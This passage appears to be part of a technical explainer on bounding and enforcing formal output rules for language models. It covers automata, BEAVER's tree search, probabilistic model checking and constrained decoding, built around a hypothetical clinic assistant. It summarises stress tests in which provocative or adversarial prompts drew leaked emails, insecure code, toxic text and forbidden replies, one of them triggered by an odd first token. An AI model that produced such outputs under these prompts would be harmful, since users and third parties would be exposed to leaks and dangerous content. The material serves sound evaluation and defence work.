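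Two equations can cover infinitely many outputs because all beginnings that lead to the same state can be grouped together. The automaton accepts the same continuations after each of them, and any given continuation is equally likely after each of them because the model's probabilities never change.

**Hidden Markov models.** A hidden Markov model (HMM) has a small memory. It is always in one of a fixed number of hidden states, each with its own token probabilities, and it moves between them at random. Suppose a model has two hidden states:

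| Hidden state | a | b | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| steady | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| erratic | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

After each letter, the model switches to the other hidden state with probability 0.2. A tester now needs one unknown for each pair of a hidden state and an unbroken automaton state, which makes four equations. Solving them gives a compliance probability of about 0.596 if the model starts steady and 0.414 if it starts erratic.

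These pairs come from the product construction used to intersect two automata. *Quantifying Opacity* (2013) uses it to compute the probability of a regular language in any finite probabilistic system of this kind. For outputs of a fixed length n, the tester can avoid solving equations by working backwards from the last token. At each position, the program goes through every combination of an automaton edge and a pair of hidden states, so with m edges and h hidden states it takes time proportional to nmh². *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same running time for sampling n tokens from an HMM-guided language model under a constraint.

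The automaton has to be deterministic, or the sum may count some outputs more than once. For example, a nondeterministic automaton for "contains bb" can start matching at either the first or the second b of bbb, so it accepts that string along two paths. But making an automaton deterministic can require very many states. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) therefore works with the nondeterministic automaton, which needs only k + 1 states for a regular expression with k symbols. Its result is accurate to within a tolerance, except for a small probability of failure.

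**Tensor networks.** Miller, Rabusseau and Terilla (2021), in *Tensor Networks for Probabilistic Sequence Modeling*, compute such sums directly from the regular expression. Their model assigns a matrix to each symbol, multiplies the matrices for a string, and squares the resulting number to get the string's relative probability. Each part of a regular expression then corresponds to an operation:

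- a symbol applies its own matrix,
- concatenation applies one operation after another,
- alternatives add their results, and
- repetition adds up an infinite series, which the program can find by solving a linear equation.

Miller and colleagues note that the method also works for HMMs and other weighted automata. In the toy model, each matrix is just a number, so the calculation fits on one line. The expression `(a|ba)*(b|ε)` describes the strings without bb. One round of the repeated part has weight 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.78, so any number of rounds has weight 1/(1 − 0.78). The optional b contributes 0.3 + 1, and stopping contributes 0.1:

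P = 1/(1 − 0.78) × 1.3 × 0.1 = 13/22

This agrees with the two equations. The sum is correct because the expression matches each string in only one way. The expression `(a|a|ba)*(b|ε)` describes the same language but would give the wrong sum.

**Transformers.** *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?* (2024) explains that a finite-state model has only finitely many next-symbol distributions. A transformer computes its next-token probabilities from the whole text so far. The automaton is in "one-b" after both ab and aab, but a transformer may assign different next-token probabilities after each. Each beginning then needs its own unknown and its own equation, so the shortcut no longer works, though this doesn't prove that no other exists.

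A tester could train a hidden Markov model (HMM) to imitate the transformer, then compute exactly the probability that the HMM breaks the specification. This would give a bound for the transformer only if the tester could also bound the difference between the two models.

### How BEAVER computes its bounds

Suresh and colleagues compute only part of the sum and keep an exact account of what remains. Their program, BEAVER, grows a tree of token sequences. Each node is the beginning of an output that hasn't broken the rule. The leaves of the tree form its frontier. A leaf is complete if it ends with the end token, and otherwise it is open. The program starts with one open leaf, the empty output, and repeats four steps:

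1. Select the open leaf with the highest probability.
2. Run the model once on that beginning to get the probability of every possible next token.
3. Add a new leaf for each token that keeps the output within the rule, and drop the others.
4. Update the bounds. The lower bound on P is the total probability of the complete leaves, and the upper bound is the total probability of all leaves.

On the toy model, the first six rounds go as follows:

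| Beginning expanded | Its probability | Added to complete leaves | Dropped | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1 | 0.1 | – | 0.100 | 1.000 |
| a | 0.6 | 0.06 | – | 0.160 | 1.000 |
| aa | 0.36 | 0.036 | – | 0.196 | 1.000 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.03 | bb (0.09) | 0.226 | 0.910 |
| aaa | 0.216 | 0.0216 | – | 0.248 | 0.910 |
| ab | 0.18 | 0.018 | abb (0.054) | 0.266 | 0.856 |

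After four rounds, P lies between 0.226 and 0.91. The difference, 0.684, is the combined probability of the four open leaves aaa, ab, ba and aab, whose continuations may or may not comply. The violation probability is therefore at least 0.09. Two more rounds raise this lower bound to 0.144, compared with the exact violation probability of 0.409.

The bounds are valid after every round, so a tester can stop at any time. The proof requires the rule to be prefix-closed, which ensures that no compliant output starts with a dropped prefix. Each compliant output is therefore either a complete leaf or a continuation of an open leaf. The total probability of a leaf's continuations can't exceed the leaf's own probability, so the upper bound is never too low. The tree is built from tokens, so each encoding of a text has its own branch, and the bounds cover them all.

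The toy model is a hard case for this method because its probability spreads over many outputs. Expanding the tree one level at a time would take 196,416 model runs and reach a depth of 24 letters before the bounds were within 0.01 of each other. Expanding the most likely leaf first takes fewer runs. Real models are often easier because they give most of the probability at each step to a few tokens.

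With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, each run could add 150,000 leaves, so the program has to discard some. In the published tests, it kept only the most likely tokens, up to 99 per cent of the probability or 500 tokens, and at most 10,000 open leaves. It added the discarded probability to the upper bound, as if every discarded beginning led to a compliant output. This keeps the bounds valid, but the gap between them can't be smaller than the total discarded probability, which averaged between 2 and 8 per cent depending on the task.

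The published algorithm counts only finished outputs, but for a regular specification the lower bound could rise faster. Suppose the clinic's assistant begins with OK and a line break with probability 0.7, and with REFER and a line break with probability 0.28. After either beginning, the first-line automaton is in a state from which every continuation passes. A program that recognised such states could add 0.98 to the lower bound for that rule before generating the rest of the advice.

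### What the tests measured

In the May 2026 version of their paper, Suresh and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi, OLMo and Mistral families. They allowed up to 100 model runs for each prompt, at temperature 1. They called a prompt risky for a model if the upper bound on compliance was below 0.9, which means that at least 10 per cent of the model's replies to that prompt certainly break the rule.

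| Rule | Prompts | Token cap | Detector | Risky prompts, by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leaked email address | 100 | 16 | A list of known addresses | 9% to 69% |
| No insecure code | 204 | 32 | A tool that looks for known insecure patterns | 5% to 57% |
| No agreement with a stereotype | 320 | 48 | A program that detects agreement, disagreement and refusal | 0% to 82% |
| No toxic text | 318 | 32 | Detoxify, a neural network, with a threshold of 0.5 | 0% to 65% |

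Only the email rule is plainly regular, since it forbids a finite list of strings. The code rule is regular if all the tool's patterns are. Nobody could write the toxicity rule down as a pattern, although the token cap makes it regular in the trivial sense that any finite set is. BEAVER can handle all four rules because it needs only a yes or no for each prefix. The bounds then hold exactly for the detector's verdicts, including its mistakes.

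The toxicity rule also shows that forcing a rule to be prefix-closed can change which replies violate it. A classifier's score can fall as a text continues, for example if a reply quotes an insult and then condemns it. Suresh and colleagues treat a reply as toxic once any prefix of it scores above 0.5. That makes their proof valid, but some replies that the classifier would accept as a whole count as violations. The stereotype rule has the same problem with a reply that agrees at first and then retracts its agreement.

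A model often did well on one rule and badly on another. For Qwen3-4B, 63 per cent of prompts were risky for email leakage and 44 per cent for insecure code, but none were for stereotypes or toxicity. Model size didn't reliably predict performance either. Gemma-3-4B had far more risky prompts than Gemma-3-12B for stereotypes (61 against 12 per cent) but fewer for insecure code (41 against 57 per cent). The prompts for every rule except the one on email included instructions meant to provoke violations, so these figures don't describe ordinary use.

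A low figure may also mean that the program ran out of budget. Suresh and colleagues give this warning about Llama-3.2-3B, which used nearly all of its 100 runs on every task. It applies equally to the two Phi-4 models, which had no risky prompts for stereotypes or toxicity but averaged 99 runs on both tasks. An upper bound may never fall below 0.9 either because the model is safe or because the program has barely explored an unsafe model's outputs. To show that a prompt is safe, the tester needs a lower bound close to 1, and the paper doesn't report lower bounds for these four tasks.

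Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.33 raised the number of risky prompts for Qwen3-4B on the code task from 68 to 110 out of 204. The lower temperature concentrates the probability on fewer outputs, so the bounds tighten faster, but it also changes the model's true violation probability, and the two effects are hard to separate. The main results list 89 risky prompts for this model at temperature 1, and the paper doesn't explain why this differs from 68.

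### The comparison with sampling

Suresh and colleagues also computed bounds from random samples, with ten times the budget. Their sampling program draws complete replies and looks up the exact probability of each new one. It adds that probability to the lower bound if the reply complies, and subtracts it from the upper bound if not. These are the average shares of risky prompts for six of the models:

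| Rule | BEAVER, 100 runs | Sampling, about 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 54.5% | 54.7% |
| Insecure code | 25.0% | 8.8% |
| Stereotypes | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| Toxicity | 10.3% | 4.0% |

The two methods perform equally well on email addresses, where outputs are so short that random sampling soon finds most of the likely ones. On longer outputs, random sampling wastes many samples on repeated replies, and it has to finish each reply even if the first few tokens break the rule.

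However, this is a weak form of sampling because it ignores how often violations occur. A budget of 1,000 runs allows about 31 replies of 32 tokens. If nine of them break the rule, the Clopper–Pearson method puts the violation probability above 14 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, even if all nine are different and individually very unlikely. The sampling program would subtract only the tiny probabilities of those nine texts from its upper bound. The comparison therefore shows that BEAVER is the better way to get bounds that hold with certainty, but not that a tester who accepts 95 per cent confidence would miss the same prompts.

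(The abstract that Suresh and colleagues published for ICLR 2026 has other headline figures: bounds six to eight times tighter, and three to four times as many high-risk cases. Those come from a different set of tasks and an equal budget for both methods.)

They also used BEAVER to measure how often models answer correctly, on 100 school mathematics problems with letters in place of numbers. The correct answer is an obligation, so a solver checks each expression once it is finished. The average bounds were much tighter than on most of the safety tasks:

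| Model | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.435 | 0.454 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.404 | 0.426 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.395 | 0.439 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.343 | 0.356 |

These bounds don't put the first three models in a clear order, although the paper claims they do, because the interval for Qwen2.5-14B contains the one for Qwen3-30B and overlaps with the one for Llama-3.3-70B. The bounds do show that Llama-3.3-70B does better than Qwen3-30B on this set and that Qwen3-4B comes last. For Qwen3-4B, the sampling program's interval was 0.341 to 0.433, about seven times as wide as the interval these bounds give.

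### Probabilistic model checking

Engineers have long used programs called probabilistic model checkers to compute similar probabilities for systems such as communication protocols. They describe the system as a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. They then write queries in a logic such as PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic), which adds probabilities to temporal operators. For instance, the query `P=? [F leaked]` returns the probability of ever reaching a state labelled "leaked". To apply this method to a language model, a program treats each possible text so far as a state. The chain is then a tree much like BEAVER's, and it must omit some texts to stay finite.

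*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* keeps the likeliest tokens at each step until their total probability reaches a threshold α or there are k of them. It assigns the remaining probability to a final state that represents all the discarded tokens. The checker's answer is exact for this truncated process. In one example, the probability of continuing the opening words of *Lolita* with nearly the original text was 0.33 for Gemma-7B and 0.06 for Gemma-2B.

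For the full model, such a figure is only a lower bound, and possibly a loose one. With α = 0.8, a run of five tokens may keep as little as 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, of the probability. The paper doesn't add the lost probability back to get an upper bound. Its runs are also very short, at two to ten tokens. For Mistral-7B, a chain of five tokens had about 255,000 states and took 13 hours to build and check.

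**Counting what the chain leaves out.** The paper's three authors supply the missing bound in a later method. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, give a separate state to every token with a probability of at least 0.5 per cent. Everything else goes to one of three final states, for low probability, invalid structure, and outputs that reach the limit of 20 tokens. If φ is a property of finished outputs, they prove that

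P_chain(φ) ≤ P_model(φ) ≤ P_chain(φ) + the probability of the three final states

The upper bound doesn't need the invalid state if the structural rules are prefix-closed, because an invalid beginning can't lead to a valid output.

Their main test used a tiny GPT-2 model with a vocabulary of 53 tokens, which plans how to manufacture a part. Each plan must have exactly one primary operation, then any number of secondary ones, then any number of finishing ones. Writing each kind of operation as one letter gives the regular expression `ps*f*`. After training on 15 per cent of the data, the model made no errors on the test set, but an average of 9.3 per cent of its probability still ended up in the low-probability state, so the test score measured only the plan that greedy decoding picks. Training on 70 per cent of the data reduced that average to 2.6 per cent.

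For the model trained on 70 per cent of the data, no plan in the chain broke the ordering rule. Spieker and colleagues point out that violations could still be among the plans left out of the chain. Their theorem puts the average violation probability between 0 and 2.6 per cent.

The method was much less precise on a larger model that writes chemical formulas and has a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens. A chemistry program judged whether each formula described a possible molecule. For the 90 prompts (out of 200) where the chain contained at least one valid formula, only a quarter of the probability reached a finished formula, so the interval for validity covered most of the range from 0 to 1. About two-thirds of that quarter belonged to impossible molecules. Spieker and colleagues can narrow an interval by going back and expanding the omitted tokens with the most probability, which makes the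 method resemble BEAVER.

### Proving that a rare violation is possible

BEAVER expands the likeliest beginnings first, so it may never reach a violation that starts with an unlikely token. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the same kind of tree in a different order. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies to a prompt and compute the average difference between the model's internal activations on the two groups. Their program prioritizes beginnings that are both fairly likely and similar to the harmful group. When the detector flags a beginning, the program adds its probability to a running total.

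The total is always a valid lower bound on the violation probability, since it counts only violations that the program has found. If the activations guide the search poorly, the total may be smaller, but it is still a valid lower bound. BEAVER's lower bound on the violation probability, 1 minus its upper bound on compliance, is the same kind of total.

Nazeri and colleagues tested prompts that asked for help with dangerous or illegal acts. In three of the four experiments, the detector was a list of three forbidden terms, so the specification was regular. Each setting had a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, and replies could be up to 128 tokens long. Ordinary sampling produced no violations, so the lower limit of the Clopper–Pearson interval was always zero. The upper limit was between 4 and 28 per cent because the budget allowed so few replies.

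The search almost always found violations, but the lower bounds it proved on their probability were tiny. In one experiment with Llama 3.2 3B at temperature 1, the lower bound was 4 × 10⁻⁷ and the Clopper–Pearson upper limit was 5.2 per cent. The true probability could be anywhere in that range, which spans five orders of magnitude. For Phi-4 at temperature 0.4, the lower bound was about 4 × 10⁻³⁴, too small to mean anything in practice by itself. The violations that the search finds are often more useful than the bound. With one of the models, an odd but recurring first token, "IAA", led to forbidden replies. A developer can use such examples to train the model further.

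The methods differ in what they promise about the violation probability for a given prompt:

| Method | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson limits | Both limits, at a chosen confidence | Any rate far below 1 in the number of samples |
| BEAVER (Suresh and colleagues) | Both bounds, with certainty | All the probability it hasn't explored |
| *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* | The exact value for a truncated model | How far the full model differs |
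| Spieker and colleagues | Both bounds, with certainty | All the probability in the final states for omitted outputs |
| Nazeri and colleagues | A lower bound, with certainty | Any new upper bound |

None of them can easily show that violations are very rare. The program needs only one violating reply to give a positive lower bound, but to give an upper bound of one in a million, it must account for all but a millionth of the model's probability. If the clinic needs such a bound, getting it from three million samples with no violations may well take less computation.

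### Access, length and prompts

All the methods in the table except Clopper–Pearson need the model's token probabilities, and the search by Nazeri and colleagues also needs the model's activations. BEAVER could still be used if an interface returned probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, as long as the tester could set the start of the reply. It would treat the other tokens as discarded, which would make its bounds wider but still valid.

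Length is a more serious obstacle. If a model's most likely token has a probability of 0.9 at every step, the most likely output of 16 tokens has a probability of 18.5 per cent, so a few model runs can account for a good part of the total. At 60 tokens, roughly the length of one of the clinic's longer replies, the figure falls to 0.18 per cent. With 100 model runs, the program couldn't finish two such replies, and the upper and lower bounds would stay far apart. The longest outputs in the safety tests had 48 tokens. The clinic's first-line rule is practical to check because a few tokens decide it, but the ban on patient numbers is harder because it applies to the whole reply.

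Each bound also applies to only one prompt. To cover many prompts, Suresh and colleagues drew 50 random adversarial texts from a fixed distribution, put each in front of the same email prompt, and ran BEAVER on all 50 results. For Llama-3.2-3B, 29 of the 50 prompts were risky, which gives a 95 per cent Clopper–Pearson interval of 43 to 72 per cent for the share of risky prompts in the distribution. For Qwen3-4B, 21 were risky, and the interval was 28 to 57 per cent. Although the bound for each prompt is certain, these intervals are statistical and apply only to that distribution. An attacker could write texts from outside it.

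*Lumos* (2025) describes the more common approach, which checks one response to each of many random prompts. Like the clinic's sample of real traffic, this approach estimates the average violation probability. The test by Suresh and colleagues instead estimates the share of prompts that are risky, meaning that their violation probability is at least 10 per cent. If every prompt had a violation probability of 6 per cent, the average would be 6 per cent but the share of risky prompts would be zero.

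If the possible inputs are few enough, the tester can check them all. The manufacturing model accepts only 7,840 different parts, and Spieker and colleagues built a chain for every part in the test set. When the model was trained on 10 per cent of the training data, they could certify for 25 per cent of those parts that it assigned at least nine-tenths of its probability to correctly ordered plans. That share rose to 97 per cent with 30 per cent of the data, and to 100 per cent with half the data. The clinic can't list every possible prompt, because its patients write in free text.

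## Enforcing the specification during generation

Tests cannot cover every message a patient might write, but if the clinic controls the decoding program, it can prevent the assistant from breaking the rules. Constrained decoding does this by masking, which gives probability zero to every token after which the token automaton could no longer reach an accepting state, and rescales the remaining probabilities.

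The mask allows the end token only in an accepting state, so every reply that ends with that token meets the specification, whatever the prompt. The guarantee doesn't cover replies that stop for another reason, such as a token cap, and it applies only to the pattern as written.

A reply can meet the clinic's rules this way and still be unsatisfactory. At 280 characters, the mask allows only the end token, so the reply may stop in the middle of a sentence. If the model is about to print PT-204518, the mask may block only the last digit. The reply can then contain PT-20451, which leaves only ten possible patients.

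Training is another common way to make a model follow a rule, but it can't make a forbidden string impossible, because softmax gives every token a positive probability. Suppose training reduces leaked patient numbers from one reply in 1,000 to one in a million. At 100,000 replies a day, the clinic should still expect a leak about every ten days, and more often if someone finds a prompt that provokes one. A mask reduces a forbidden string's probability to zero for every prompt, but only when the decoding program applies it, while the effects of training stay with the model wherever it runs.

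### Running out of tokens

The mask permits a token if some completion, however long, would satisfy the specification. A model can therefore keep choosing permitted tokens until it reaches the length cap without producing what the specification requires.

In *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax*, Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni (2026) used an open-source library to constrain GPT-2 Large to simple patterns of English words, with a limit of 64 tokens. Only 20.5 per cent of the outputs matched the required pattern. For example, if the second word must be "cat" but "cat" is unlikely after the first word, the model may keep adding letters to the first word until it runs out of tokens.

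Newer models fail this way too, though less often. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B write function calls in JSON with a limit of 128 tokens in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*. With ordinary masking, nearly 5 per cent of the calls broke the specification.

They fix this by working backwards from the cap. At the last position, only accepting states are allowed. One position earlier, the allowed states are those from which a single token can lead to an accepting state, and so on back to the start. The program then permits a token only if the output can still be completed within the remaining tokens. With this change, every call met the specification. Generation took 10 per cent longer than without constraints, compared with 8 per cent longer for ordinary masking.

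The clinic's specification hardly needs this, because its only obligation concerns the first line. After that line, the automaton is in an accepting state at every step, so a length cap can leave a sentence unfinished but can't cause a violation.

### Dead ends

A program can also be left with no token to choose if it applies top-k filtering before the mask, because the mask may exclude all of the k most likely tokens. This can't happen under plain sampling, because every permitted token has a positive probability.

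In *A formal approach for understanding the behavior of constrained language models*, Iturbide, Yovine and Carrasco asked GPT-2 for a real number between 0 and 1. They kept the 200 most likely tokens at each step, then allowed only those that fit the format "0." followed by digits. After "0." and a digit from 1 to 5, the only remaining choice was to stop, and after any other digit there were no choices left. Generation therefore failed with probability 0.434 and could produce only 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5.

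Applying the mask first would avoid these dead ends, but the program would then sometimes have to choose tokens that the model considers very unlikely. Iturbide and colleagues keep the order and add backtracking:

1. When the program gets stuck, it removes the last token.
2. It records that this token is forbidden after that beginning, and keeps the record for later runs.
3. It rescales the other probabilities and draws again.
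4. If no token remains there either, it goes back another step.

Although they prove that forbidding these tokens doesn't change which outputs the program can produce, it does change how often each one appears. Suppose half of all attempts begin with A and half with B, and nine in ten of those beginning with A reach a dead end, while none of those beginning with B do. With backtracking, half of the finished outputs still begin with A. If the program instead discarded each failed attempt and started over, only one in eleven finished outputs would begin with A.

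Iturbide and colleagues also computed what Qwen3-4B writes when a constraint allows only numbers. They used the model's default decoding settings and explored outputs up to a length of four. When they asked for a positive integer, about 22 per cent of the probability went to numbers with a decimal point. When they asked for a number between −1 and 1, only about half the probability went to numbers in that range, and none went to negative numbers.

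### How masking changes the distribution

Masking also distorts the relative probabilities of the model's compliant outputs, even when there are no dead ends.

Let c(q) be the probability that an unconstrained output complies if the automaton is now in state q. If a token has probability p and leads from q to r, its probability among compliant outputs is

p × c(r) / c(q)

Masking replaces c(r)/c(q) with the same factor for every permitted token, so it ignores how likely each one is to lead to a violation later.

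In the previous section's toy model, which writes b with probability 0.3, the compliance probability is 13/22 from "clear" and 10/22 from "one-b". Among the outputs without bb, the first token is therefore b with probability 0.3 × 10/13, or 0.231. Under masking, that probability stays at 0.30 because the mask allows every token at the start.

| State | Next token | Under masking | Among compliant outputs |
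|---|---|---|---|
| clear | a | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| clear | b | 0.300 | 0.231 |
| clear | stop | 0.100 | 0.169 |
| one-b | a | 0.857 | 0.780 |
| one-b | stop | 0.143 | 0.220 |

The error depends on the number of b's. After each b, masking divides the next token's probability by 0.7, so it multiplies the original probability of an output with k b's by 1/0.7ᵏ. The correct factor is 22/13 for every compliant output. Outputs with no b are therefore 41 per cent too rare, and those with five b's are 3.5 times as common as they should be.

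This bias could reverse the clinic's advice. Suppose a patient describes chest pain, and the model starts its reply with OK with probability 0.7 and REFER with probability 0.3. After OK it usually continues on the same line, as in "OK, but see a doctor today", and starts a new line 1 per cent of the time. After REFER it starts a new line 90 per cent of the time. Masking puts OK on the first line in 70 per cent of replies. Among the replies that meet the first-line rule without masking, 0.007/(0.007 + 0.27), or 2.5 per cent, have OK on the first line.

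### Reducing the bias

The simplest correction is rejection sampling. The program has the model write a reply, discards it if it breaks the specification, and tries again. This samples exactly from the model's distribution over compliant outputs, and the average number of attempts is 1 divided by the compliance probability. If the model breaks a rule once in 1,000 replies, the program generates only about 0.1 per cent more replies, so the clinic could enforce its ban on patient numbers this way. However, the clinic could not show a reply until it was finished, and rejection sampling is impractical for prompts where the model almost never complies.

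**Sequential Monte Carlo** works for stricter rules. The program writes several outputs, called particles, in parallel and gives each a weight. To cancel the distortion, it multiplies each weight at every step by the share of probability that remained after masking, which is 0.7 after each b in the toy model. It then redraws the particles in proportion to their weights. As the number of particles grows, the results approach the correct distribution.

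**Guides built from hidden Markov models (HMMs)** reduce the number of particles needed. The equations that give c(q) exactly for an HMM don't work for a transformer, so Dang and colleagues train an HMM to approximate the language model. They then combine the HMM with the automaton and use the result to favour tokens that are likely to lead to a compliant output. Training the HMM needs about two million samples from the language model, which take about two hours to generate on one graphics processor.

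They tested the method on 500 requests for database queries in SQL. The table gives the percentage of correct queries:

| Method | 1 particle | 4 particles | 8 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary masking | 59.8 | 65.4 | 67.2 |
| Masking with a token budget | 59.0 | 66.8 | 69.0 |
| HMM guide | 56.2 | 67.9 | 69.1 |

Adding particles helped far more than adding the guide, which made results worse when there was only one particle. With 500 requests, differences of one or two points could be due to chance. In a separate speed test, the guide made generation three to ten times slower than unconstrained generation.

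*Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* shows a clearer benefit on harder rules. Its test used 500 rules about where and how often certain words must appear, and GPT-5.6 Luna graded the compliant outputs from 1 to 4:

| Method | Qwen3.5-2B: compliance | Quality | Gemma-4-E2B: compliance | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 38.0% | 1.89 | 45.4% | 2.70 |
| Ordinary masking | 100% | 1.75 | 100% | 1.84 |
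| HMM guide | 100% | 2.44 | 100% | 2.48 |

The first row probably covers easier rules, because it includes only the outputs that complied without help. The other two rows both cover all 500 rules, so they can be compared directly with each other. One rule required a word to appear on both sides of "and". With ordinary masking, the model wrote a normal sentence, repeated "end" more than 40 times, and added the missing words just before the limit. With the guide, it wrote one natural sentence. The guide took about 28 seconds per output, compared with under three for masking. The paper's theorems limit the error in the HMM's probabilities, but not the difference between the HMM and the language model.

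### Diffusion language models

The methods so far assume the model writes from left to right. A diffusion language model instead starts with a text of blanks and fills them in over several steps, often several positions at a time. Within a step, it draws the token for each position independently, so tokens that are acceptable separately can form an invalid text. For example, if a two-character number may be "1." or ".1", independent draws can produce "..".

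In *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, Dang and Ermon (2026) sample the tokens at all positions jointly. At each step, the model supplies token probabilities for every position. The program works backwards through the text and computes, for each position and automaton state, the total probability of the continuations that end in an accepting state. It then uses these totals to sample a complete text.

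With a deterministic automaton, this gives exactly the right distribution for that step. The distribution for the whole process can still be biased, because the model's later predictions depend on which positions the program has already filled. The program added 4 per cent to the running time when it split the text into halves and sampled them in parallel, compared with 114 per cent when it worked through the positions one by one.

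Some diffusion models represent the whole text as lists of numbers, gradually remove noise from them, and produce tokens only at the end. For these models, Kim and colleagues use the automaton to compute the probability that the current numbers would turn into an allowed text. With the pattern `c(a|u)t`, suppose the model gives c a probability of 0.7 in the first position, a and u probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5 in the second, and t a probability of 0.5 in the third. The probability of an allowed text is then 0.7 × (0.3 + 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.28. The program adjusts the numbers that represent the text in the direction that raises this probability.

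This steering does not guarantee a match, but 92.9 per cent of outputs matched the word patterns, compared with 20.5 per cent for constrained GPT-2 Large. On JSON layouts, steering did somewhat worse than constrained GPT-2 Large (68.4 against 77.0 per cent).

### Effects on answer quality

Whether constraints make answers worse depends partly on how researchers score the unconstrained answers. Nguyen and colleagues compared four ways of answering. The percentages are for correct answers:

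| Task and model | Free text | Constrained throughout | Free text, answer extracted by a larger model | Free reasoning, then a constrained answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, LLaMA3-8B | 66.2 | 48.9 | 74.7 | 77.9 |
| School mathematics, Gemma2-9B | 82.7 | 84.2 | 86.5 | 86.9 |
| Joining last letters, LLaMA3-8B | 41.9 | 28.0 | 70.1 | 70.3 |
| Joining last letters, Gemma2-9B | 9.3 | 39.0 | 56.8 | 58.4 |
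| Tracking swapped objects, LLaMA3-8B | 1.0 | 15.7 | 27.0 | 39.2 |

Constraining the reasoning itself seems to reduce accuracy for these models, since the last two columns are both higher than "constrained throughout" in every row. The loss may be partly due to the prompts, which asked for a set phrase such as "answer is:" and didn't describe the required JSON layout. The first two columns alone suggest that constraints help in three cases and hurt in two, but that comparison is less reliable because the first column counts an answer only if it follows the set phrase and matches the expected text exactly. A model that reasons correctly and ends with "Helga!" instead of "A" gets no credit. The last two columns remove most of this problem.

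The method in the last column avoids most of the loss without a second model. The program lets the model reason freely and applies the constraint only after the model produces a trigger, such as the end token. The clinic's first-line rule needs something similar, because it makes the assistant give its verdict before any explanation. The clinic could let the model reason in text that patients don't see, and constrain only the reply.

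Other results support the view that constraints help when a model knows the answer but gets the format wrong. In Dang and Ermon's tests with random sampling, the diffusion model Dream-7B chose the correct function call 22.3 per cent of the time without the constraint and 69.0 per cent with it. Most of its unconstrained calls were invalid. In mathematics problems where the constraint applied only to marked expressions, accuracy under greedy decoding changed by less than half a percentage point.

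Forcing a model to include words it wouldn't otherwise have generated can be much more damaging. When Kim and colleagues applied an earlier constraint method to LLaDA-8B, another diffusion model, the perplexity of its text rose from 23.9 to 222.8. Perplexity is higher when a second language model predicts the text less well.

### Measuring a model that runs under a constraint

Perfect compliance under a constraint does not show how a model behaves without it. On one set of function calls in a Python-like format, unconstrained Dream-7B followed the required format in 4.4 per cent of random samples and unconstrained LLaDA-8B in 68.3 per cent. With the constraint, both scored 100 per cent.

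A constraint can solve the task for the model. Dang and Ermon also tested a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number by arithmetic. Their automaton allowed only correct equations that ended in the target, and both models' scores rose to 100 per cent. These scores show that the automaton was correct, but they don't measure the models' ability to do arithmetic.

To find out how often the model complies by itself, the clinic can test it with the mask switched off. If the program uses ordinary masking, the clinic can also estimate this rate from its normal logs. At each step, the program records the share of the model's probability that fell on tokens the mask allowed, and at the end of the reply it multiplies these shares. The average of these products over many replies is an unbiased estimate of the unconstrained model's compliance probability, provided that replies cut off before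 complying count as zero. This works because masking divides a compliant reply's original probability by this product.

In the toy model, the product contains a factor of 0.7 for each b in the output, and the average is 13/22, the same compliance probability as before. The estimate can vary a lot if a few replies have much larger products than the rest. But it lets the clinic see whether a new version of the model has become more likely to print patient numbers, even though the mask blocks all of them.

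## Measuring how well a pattern stands in for what was meant

A mask can guarantee that no reply contains PT- followed by six digits. But the clinic's aim is to keep its patients' identities private, and a reply that gives a patient's full name would still pass the check. The clinic needs to know how often the pattern's result differs from a person's judgment. Each difference is either a false alarm, where the pattern rejects an acceptable output, or a miss, where it accepts an unacceptable one. No algorithm can avoid every error for an undecidable policy, but most errors have simpler causes.

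### Why a pattern gives the wrong verdict

Suppose the clinic doesn't want its assistant to tell patients to stop their medicine, and forbids the phrase "stop taking". Each row of the table pairs an acceptable output with an unacceptable one that gets the same verdict:

| Cause | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Verdict on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | The leaflet says "stop taking them if you get a rash". Do you have one? | Stop taking them. | Reject |
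| Negation | Don't stop taking them. | Stop taking them. | Reject |
| Paraphrase | You still need them. | You can do without them now. | Accept |
| Translation | Continuez vos comprimés. | Arrêtez vos comprimés. | Accept |
| Who asks | "Stop taking them", to a patient whose doctor has ended the treatment | The same words, to a patient who depends on the tablets | Reject |
| Several outputs | The assistant turns away 5% of patients in every age group | It turns away 5% of younger patients and 10% of older ones | Accept |

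An exception can fix one error and cause another. If the clinic allows "stop taking" after "don't", the pattern accepts "Don't stop taking them", but it also accepts "If you don't stop taking them, you'll get worse".

Pairs of examples that differ as little as possible are a good way to find such errors. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) uses such pairs to test how models respond to requests. It contains 250 safe requests that sound unsafe and 200 unsafe ones made by slightly editing them. For example, "kill a Python process", which means stopping a program, became "kill a person". The clinic could write similar pairs of replies and add them to its list of example strings.

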